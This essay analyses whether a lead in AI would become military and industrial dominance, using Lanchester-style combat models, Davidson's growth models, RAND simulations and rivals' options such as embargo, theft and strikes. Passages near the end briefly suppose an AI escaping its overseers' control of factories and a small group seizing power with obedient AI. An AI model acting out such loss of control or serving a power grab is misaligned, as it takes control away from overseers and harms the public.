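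ships lost = (missiles arriving − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

In a missile battle, the first shot or a modest improvement in weapons or software can matter more than a threefold advantage in numbers. Suppose three ships fire 20 accurate missiles each at nine enemy ships. Each of the nine can intercept four missiles, and two hits disable a ship. Of the 60 missiles, 24 get through, enough to disable all nine ships before they fire. But if better software let each ship intercept seven missiles, the nine ships could stop all 60.

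*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) argues that both formulas apply to drone warfare. Troops who gather within reach of enemy drones are easy targets, so Hughes's formula favours spreading out. Once an army has suppressed the drones, it can concentrate its troops for an assault, and Lanchester's law applies again.

### When one side replaces its losses faster

Lanchester's basic equations leave out production. Adding a constant monthly supply of new weapons to each side changes the strength formula to:

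fighting strength = individual effectiveness × (starting force + monthly replacements × T)²

Here T = 1/√(αβ) is the number of months it would take two evenly matched forces to each shrink by 63% if neither received replacements.

Suppose that the side with 100 aircraft builds five a month and the side with 300 builds 30. If T is three months, the comparison is between 115 and 390 aircraft, and the smaller side's aircraft must be about 11.5 times as effective as the enemy's, rather than the nine times that the starting forces alone would require. If T is 12 months, they must be about 17 times as effective. In a very slow war, the starting forces hardly matter and the requirement approaches (30 ÷ 5)² = 36 times. A technological lead that would win a short war could therefore be much too small to win a long one.

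### Updating weapons already in the field

Software can increase effectiveness without most of the production delays, because an army can install an update on weapons it already has.

Russian jamming in Ukraine disrupted the satellite guidance of rockets fired by HIMARS, an American truck-mounted launcher. CNN reported in May 2023 that American and Ukrainian officials had to keep adjusting the HIMARS software to counter the jamming. A similar fix for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces use, took about a day in 2022, according to Dave Tremper, then a Pentagon official in charge of electronic warfare.

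In 2025 Russia changed the flight of its Iskander ballistic missiles so that they dived steeply or swerved near the end, which made them harder for Patriot interceptors to hit. The Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August to 6% in September. A shortage of interceptors may also have contributed to the fall. Iskanders already had steering fins, so Russia probably changed mostly their guidance software, though it hasn't confirmed this.

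If the new flight path caused the whole fall in interceptions, it let 94 of every 100 missiles through instead of 63. Russia would have had to fire 149 missiles to get 94 through at the August rate, so the change was worth about as much as a 50% increase in missile production. Ukraine shares data on its interceptions with the Pentagon and Patriot's makers so that they can update the system's software too, but the updates have tended to lag behind Russian changes.

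Existing hardware limits what a software update can do. Davis calculates that a small drone could carry one of Nvidia's H100 AI chips and a spare battery but power the chip for only about 10 seconds. Most drones therefore rely on a ground station for heavy computing, and jamming can cut the link between them. Smaller AI models can run on board, but an update can't increase a drone's range or the size of its warhead.

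### Planning and targeting

AI can also help commanders find targets and choose which weapons to use against them. The Republic of Agora (2025) reports that automatic target recognition and data processing let Israel carry out "orders of magnitude more strikes" in Gaza and Lebanon than it otherwise could have. NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven planning and targeting system was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

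Planning software doesn't remove the need for production, because finding more targets makes an army use up its missiles sooner. The software can make each missile more effective, but if a force wastes half its missiles on decoys and targets it has already destroyed, even perfect planning can at most double their effect. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used up years of stockpiled missiles in weeks, even though they had AI to help them. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that the air campaign failed anyway. If so, more efficient targeting might not have helped, since a country can hit most of its targets without making its enemy give in.

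### Cyberattacks on weapons and factories

A cyberattack reduces the enemy's usable force without requiring new weapons. Under the square law, disabling half of an enemy's weapons cuts its strength by three quarters while they stay disabled. Mitre asks what the US government would do if an AI company could suddenly supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of people. That many programmers might find weaknesses in command networks, air defences and power grids much faster than defenders could repair them.

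Attacks on factories have so far had smaller effects. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, or about a tenth of a year's output. A country whose rival produces three times as much would have to keep the rival's factories shut for about 35 weeks a year to bring the rival's output down to its own. No publicly known cyberattack seems to have stopped a country's weapons production for close to that long.

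AI could make such attacks much more damaging, but it could also strengthen the defence. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that whoever first gets powerful AI for cyber operations will have an advantage that is "significant but perishable". The leader could repair its own software and hide malicious code in its opponent's systems, but the opponent could eventually use similar AI to do the same. Cyberattacks therefore look most useful at the start of a war, when a few weeks of confusion could decide whether a landing succeeds or a fleet survives, and much less suitable for holding back a larger industry for years.

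### The American offset tradition

American planners have used technology to offset larger enemy forces since the early Cold War, when they relied on nuclear weapons to deter Soviet armies in Europe. In the 1970s, the Pentagon turned to stealth aircraft, guided weapons and sensors that could find tanks far behind the front. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Soviet military theorists believed that such weapons undercut the advantage of having more troops and attacking in successive waves.

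However, neither offset let the United States avoid producing weapons. Its nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, which required a huge new industry. Many of the weapons begun in the 1970s took around a decade to reach units, and their first large test came against Iraq in 1991.

The United States also had a much larger economy than the Soviet Union. It could probably have matched the Soviet army tank for tank if it had been willing to pay, but the offsets were cheaper. Today, China has more industry than the United States, so if a new American weapon works, China may be able to build more copies of it.

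*Offset X Evolved* (2025), by the Washington think tank SCSP, proposes relying more on rapid adaptation than on any particular weapon. It predicts that a force able to improve its equipment and tactics overnight will crush one that takes years to buy anything. But SCSP also calls drones and the industry that makes them a true measure of a country's strategic depth, so this approach still depends partly on factories.

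### RAND on quantity and quality

AI might strengthen the side with more weapons. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI that exploit mass and deception.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how the RAND team used the Me 262, the German jet fighter, to gauge how large an advantage in quality can get. The team estimated that the jet was nine times as lethal as the American P-51 and suggested that no side is likely to gain a much larger advantage over a sophisticated opponent. They then imagined 300 aircraft with that advantage fighting 950 simpler drones. The square law gives the better aircraft a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

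The larger force could also be cheaper. RAND estimates that a Chinese J-20, a crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If the 300 better aircraft cost as much as J-20s, the 950 drones would cost only about two thirds as much. Under the square law, an aircraft that costs 4.7 times as much has to be 4.7², or about 22, times as effective to be worth buying. AI contributes to this saving by replacing the pilot, which removes the need for an ejection seat, life support and most training flights.

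This is a good argument against buying a few very expensive aircraft, but it depends on all 950 drones reaching the battle and finding the enemy. If strength grew in proportion to numbers rather than to their square, the better aircraft would win easily, with a strength of 2,700 against 950. The limit of nine is also a guess based on one aircraft in 1945.

In another RAND publication, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) suggest that large numbers of cheap drones could let the United States defeat an opponent with larger forces. This would work best if the opponent kept buying expensive weapons. If both sides switched to cheap ones, the side that could make more would tend to have the advantage.

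### Hiding against finding

Sensors and AI could find far more of an enemy's forces than human analysts can, but the RAND team expects hiding to remain possible. They describe "fog of war machines", an idea that appeared earlier in War on the Rocks. These are AI systems that would direct decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. If an army hides 100 real launchers among 900 convincing decoys, nine in ten enemy missiles will be wasted on decoys.

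The RAND team gives two reasons why even a superintelligent AI could struggle to see through this. The first is that combining reports from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This reason is fairly weak, because approximate answers to such problems are often good enough in practice. The second, much stronger reason is that an AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, and a launcher inside a tunnel may give off nothing for a sensor to detect.

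Concealment partly offsets the advantage of numbers. An army that can't see its targets has to fire blindly, so its fighting strength grows in proportion to its numbers rather than to their square. A small force with excellent weapons and cheap decoys could therefore do better than the RAND team's aircraft example suggests. Factories have to make the decoys too, but an inflatable launcher is much easier to make than a real one.

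### Could a large enough lead make numbers irrelevant?

Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence would create a gap far larger than any in the RAND comparison. In *Situational Awareness*, he asks readers to imagine the military inventions of the 20th century arriving in less than a decade, from horses and rifles to tanks, then supersonic jets and nuclear weapons, then stealth. An army of 1914 could not have made up for lacking those weapons by adding more cavalry.

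Aschenbrenner even expects a lead of a couple of years to overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles before their owner could launch them. He writes that "it would simply be no contest". Some of these weapons would still have to be made in factories, although the superhuman hacking he also expects would not need them.

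The Gulf War gives this view some support. The coalition destroyed almost 100 Iraqi tanks for each one it lost. Taken at face value, that much extra effectiveness would make up for being outnumbered about ten to one, even under the square law. The figure is unreliable because aircraft destroyed many of the tanks and Iraqi crews abandoned others, but it shows that the RAND limit of nine doesn't hold against a weaker opponent. The disagreement is largely about whether a country without superintelligence would be a sophisticated opponent or a weak one like Iraq.

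The war in Ukraine can't settle whether better weapons and software can make up for smaller numbers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) found that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other's innovations. The two armies have similar technology, so their experience is a better guide to the effects of a technological lead of a few months than to those of a lead of several decades.

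Peacetime trials could provide more useful evidence. An air force could pit AI-designed or AI-upgraded drones against three times as many of its existing drones, to see whether the new ones overcome the ninefold disadvantage. The opposing team should have several months to adapt, because an advantage that disappears after a change of tactics would not replace much production. The armed forces could also test whether AI can find mobile launchers and submarines when another AI is hiding them.

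The most informative test of cyberattacks would measure how many weapons an AI could disable on realistic copies of military networks, and for how long. If the AI kept most of them disabled for months, even after defenders used AI to repair their software, Aschenbrenner's view would look much stronger. If defenders restored most of them within days, the attacker would still have to win the rest of the war with the weapons it could make.

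## Would a lead in AI become a lead in production before rivals caught up?

A country that reaches AGI first is the only one able to use it until its rivals reach it too. If the United States were first, it would also start with less industry than China, so it would have to expand its manufacturing considerably just to match China's.

### How long a head start would the leader need?

Imagine that a rival starts with R times as much industry as the leader, and that a country's industry doubles every d years once it has AGI. The leader draws level after log₂(R) doublings, so:

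head start needed = d × log₂(R)

| Rival's industry at the start | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times the leader's (China's lead in manufacturing value added) | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 12 times (China's lead in steel) | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |

These figures are an illustration and not a forecast. They assume that industry grows at full speed from the day AGI arrives, that both countries eventually double equally fast, and that one number can describe a whole industrial base. Above all, they assume that the rival stands still until it has AGI of its own. If its industry instead doubles every D years in the meantime, the formula becomes:

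head start needed = log₂(R) ÷ (1/d − 1/D)

Ordinary growth in a rival's industry would barely delay the leader in catching up. A leader whose industry doubles every year would match a rival with three times the industry in 1.6 years if the rival didn't grow, and in 1.7 years if the rival grew by 5% a year, which doubles its industry every 14 years. But the rival might already have AI that is nearly as good. If that let the rival's industry double every three years, the leader would need 2.4 years, or 9.5 years if its own industry took two years to double instead of one.

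Binder claims that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, enough to put the leader a third ahead of a rival that began three times as large. However, in Binder's own model of the transition, energy output takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If both countries follow that path, double every year afterwards, and start two years apart, the rival still produces about twice as much energy four years after the leader starts. The leader catches up only after a little more than seven years. Machinery output grows much faster at first, so the leader could catch up sooner in machine tools than in electricity, but it would still be behind if war came in the first few years.

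### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The calculation so far assumes that both countries end up doubling at the same speed, which would fix the ratio between them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if larger economies grew faster. AGI lets a country turn output into more robots and AI workers, which produce more output, so its growth rate could keep rising. Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

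Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how fast it grows. Suppose two countries have 60% and 40% of world output, and k is set so that the larger one starts by growing 10% a year. After nine years, the larger country's output has risen from 60 to 600 and the smaller country's from 40 to 100. The larger country's share has gone from 60% to 86% without attacking the smaller one. The formula gives infinite output at ten years, so growth would have to slow before then, but the lead could already be very large.

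Davidson discusses four objections. One is that countries trade, so growth should be compared between trading blocs rather than single countries. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

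The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. But Britain's rise took well over a century, so it is weak evidence about what a country could do with a lead of a year or two.

Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on steps carried out in several countries, and an American break with its suppliers might cut everyone's output to a third. Davidson replies that the United States would still have more than half of what remained, could separate gradually, and might use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms. If output doubled every week, the United States would also recover within two weeks. But if it doubled every year, recovery would take 1.6 years, as long as the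 whole head start needed against a rival three times as large. China has the more complete set of factories for most goods other than advanced chips, so it would lose less from a break in trade in those goods.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to others through trade, copying, theft or independent invention. Rivals can copy each new technology that the leader has to discover. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their AI on the answers of a model that they pay to use, hack the model's maker, or buy a robot and take it apart.

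If a human team took several years to copy a robot, a country doubling its production every year would be far ahead by the time the copies appeared. But rivals would also have AI to speed up the copying, even if it were somewhat worse. A rival that needed a year to copy the robot and open a production line would fall one doubling behind, which it could make up for if it had three times the industry.

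To stop diffusion, a government would have to block many sales that its companies wanted to make, which would also lower the country's output. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this by default. It might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to control the economy, or, more plausibly, if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries from catching up.

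The last objection is that partners may refuse to form a bloc to outgrow the others, because the bloc could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

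Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. The article deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. A country that expected its share of world output to fall from 40% to 14% would have a strong reason to use force.

An appendix covers whether a single company could do the same. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so a company that started with $1 trillion would need nine doublings to overtake it. If the company's monopoly on the best AI lasted nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson originally thought this probably wouldn't happen, because he expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and overtaking the rest of the world at that rate would take almost nine years. He later judged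 it more plausible for a company whose AI had already improved itself far beyond AGI.

### Where would the new factories be?

Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if American companies have a large lead in AI. AI supplies cheap cognitive work, which is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. For instance, an American AI might show workers at a German company how to build robots with the machines it already owns. If several AI companies competed to provide this help, the German company might keep most of the profit. The first robots would then build more robots nearby, so most manufacturing would stay outside the United States.

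American companies might try to buy the foreign factories, but a factory's location probably matters more for weapons production than who owns it. A host government can tax a factory, take over its output or ban its exports. German robot plants would greatly help the United States in a war that Germany had joined, but they might not help at all in a war over Taiwan that Germany wanted to avoid.

Washington could ban AI companies from selling their services abroad. Davidson points out that this would cost them much of their revenue and could drive their customers to Chinese AI. Selling only to allies would be a compromise, but Chinese models would then run China's factories, the largest collection in the world.

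### Could China trail in AI and still win in production?

Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss this question in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode on whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. The answer depends partly on how far behind China would be.

The American lead in advanced AI models is currently short. The research group Epoch AI puts it at "months", according to the Chinese-language news site Chinese Press. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open models, which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model about three months behind the leading public models in December. If industry doubled every year, three months of extra growth would add 19% to American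 output and seven months would add 50%. Neither would make up even for China's 1.6-fold lead in manufacturing value added.

These estimates compare publicly available models, but American companies have stronger ones that they have not released. A gap of a few months could also matter much more if AI were improving itself quickly. Even then, the gap would have little effect on production unless AI also sped up factory construction.

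China also has more factories ready to use the AI. It operates roughly 2 million industrial robots and now makes most of the new ones it installs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a Chinese strategy of fitting cheaper models to the needs of particular industries, on the theory that this will bring benefits sooner than building the most advanced models. If the theory is right, Chinese factories will already have the sensors, software and habits they need when better AI arrives.

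China may also approve construction faster. The journal American Affairs contrasts the light American regulation of software with the legal limits on building power plants, transmission lines and heavy industry. If China got AGI six months after the United States, but approved a robot factory in four months while the United States took 18, the first Chinese factory would open eight months before the first American one, assuming equal construction times. The United States could prevent this by approving sites in advance or suspending its rules in an emergency, if it did so before its lead ran out.

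A government that can hold down consumption has a more lasting advantage. Binder estimates that an economy doubles every 20 months if it reinvests half its output, and about every 12 if it reinvests everything. If the American economy reinvested half its output and started twice as large as a Chinese economy that reinvested everything, China would catch up in two and a half years. Americans might also accept lower consumption if they thought they were losing an arms race, though an elected government would probably find it harder to impose.

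There are good reasons to doubt that China would win. Robots need chips, and the Brookings Institution reports that American export controls, weaker domestic chips and less capital are holding back Chinese AI companies. These companies have partly compensated with more efficient models, but that would not produce enough chips for tens of millions of robots. Automation would also reduce the value of China's huge manufacturing workforce, though China would still have its machines, mines and power stations. Binder argues that a state with few people but automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous state without it.

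In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss whether a US lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. They suggest that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. That capacity could matter early for missile defence, but industry in space would come much too late to affect the first rounds of factory building on Earth.

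### When do early leads last?

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Tobias Sytsma (2026), models a leading bloc and a following one. It tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Some forces, such as imitation, close the gaps, while others widen them. AI's makers learn how to improve it from its wide use, better AI leads to wider use, and the resulting income pays for more hardware.

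When hardware is plentiful and AI does not directly speed up its own development, a lead grows if:

learning from use × extra use from better AI > closing rate of the quality gap × closing rate of the use gap

In one of Sytsma's examples, each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year on its own, and each feedback has a strength of 0.9. The lead grows even though rivals copy quickly, because the product of the feedbacks (0.81) is far larger than the product of the closing rates (0.04). In another example, the feedbacks are only 0.05 and 0.1, and each gap would close at 0.25 a year. The lead disappears because the product of the feedbacks (0.005) is smaller than the product of the closing rates (0.0625).

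Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. These are the results when investment responds quickly to income:

| Length of the early lead | Gap closes | Gap widens, but less than 100-fold | Leader's income at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
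| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer lead made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. It mattered far more whether better AI directly sped up its own improvement, as it did in 96% of the cases that reached a hundredfold gap.

The high percentages in the table mostly reflect Sytsma's assumptions. The rate at which the quality gap changes by itself could range from −0.3 to +0.5, and any positive value makes a lead in AI self-reinforcing. About 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations therefore began with a self-reinforcing lead, and 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500. The model is useful for showing which conditions would make a lead last, but Sytsma warns against treating its percentages as forecasts.

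Even with self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap also took about ten years on average to appear, which is a long time in a weapons race. A country can win a war with a much smaller advantage, but a gap that grows over a decade gives its rivals time to respond.

Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that countries can deploy it reliably. Jacob Stokes, however, argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to turn the capability into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes be unworkable. AGI would have to perform particular valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, a better scheduling system would do little for a missile maker that has too few rocket motors.

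The CNAS report lists loss of control over the AI as one of five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power. This risk could shorten the head start, because a careful government would test its AI before letting it run explosives plants and robot factories. If testing took a year, a two-year lead would double output instead of quadrupling it. A government that feared its rival might skip the tests and risk losing control of the factories.

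An economy can double by building more of the same factories, as in Binder's model, which assumes no new technology. A country that grew this way would have twice as many missiles of the kind it already knew how to make. Forethought's podcast with Davidson and MacAskill may therefore overstate the advantage when it suggests that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, because economies have recently taken about 30 years to double.

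### What could rivals do about a visible build-up?

CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor observable. Thousands of new factories would be much harder to hide. Satellites would see the construction, and suppliers would notice the orders for machine tools and transformers. Rivals would probably know about a large build-up years before it produced a decisive number of weapons, and they could act to shorten the head start:

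remaining head start = AI lead − time the leader loses to interference − time the rival saves by theft

A country with a 24-month lead would have only six months left if an embargo delayed it by eight months and its rival saved ten by stealing its technology. If output doubled every year, the country could increase it 1.4-fold in those six months, compared with fourfold over the full 24.

An **embargo** is the easiest response to reverse. Rhodium Group warns that China's hold on magnets and batteries threatens the supply chains for the industrial robots and humanoids that an American build-up would need. China could tighten its existing export controls, and an embargo would hurt most at the start, before new refineries and magnet plants had opened. The United States and its allies could cut off China's supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. But a country that imposes an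 embargo also loses customers and encourages the target to build its own supply.

A trained model is a computer file, so stealing it could erase most of an AI lead at once. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, but a country with three times the owner's industry would gain more from it than the owner did. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. According to Chinese Press, Stokes concedes that for decades the American government hasn't been organised to steal technical secrets. Robots and factory designs would be harder to steal completely, because much of the knowledge lies in how workers set up and run the machines.

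**Sabotage or attack** would destroy part of the industry itself. If an attack destroys a fraction f of a steadily growing industrial base, the delay is:

time lost = d × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))

Losing a quarter of its industry would set a country back about five months if output doubled every year, but 20 months if it doubled every four years, as energy output does at the start of Binder's transition. An attacker therefore has a reason to strike early, while growth is slow. It would also do better to target a few plants that everything else depends on, such as chip factories, since losing one could delay the rest for years.

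Sytsma's simulations support the same conclusion. When AI could improve itself and the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, a strong effort to deny the leader chips, supplies and infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases. The same effort worked about a quarter of the time if it was made early enough. Without self-improvement, the late effort still worked in 93% of cases. A government that couldn't tell whether the leader's AI could improve itself might decide that waiting was too dangerous.

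American analysts are already discussing attacks. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse how and when they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes includes strikes on Chinese data centres among the options. William Hartung, an arms analyst quoted by Chinese Press, calls such strikes extremely reckless because they could start a war between two nuclear powers over something that China might never do. China could apply Stokes's reasoning to American data centres or robot factories.

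The threat of an attack might shorten the head start even if no attack succeeded. A leader that expected one would have to spend part of its output on air defences, shelters and weapons, so its factories would multiply more slowly. If war broke out in the second year, most of the planned factories would not yet exist, and the leader would have to fight with roughly the industry it started with.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), two RAND researchers argue that the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage makes the race dangerous. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets AGI first. For factories, resilience would mean stockpiled magnets, spare transformers and more than one plant for each important part.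 These measures would divert money and equipment from faster growth, but a rival would gain less from attacking early.
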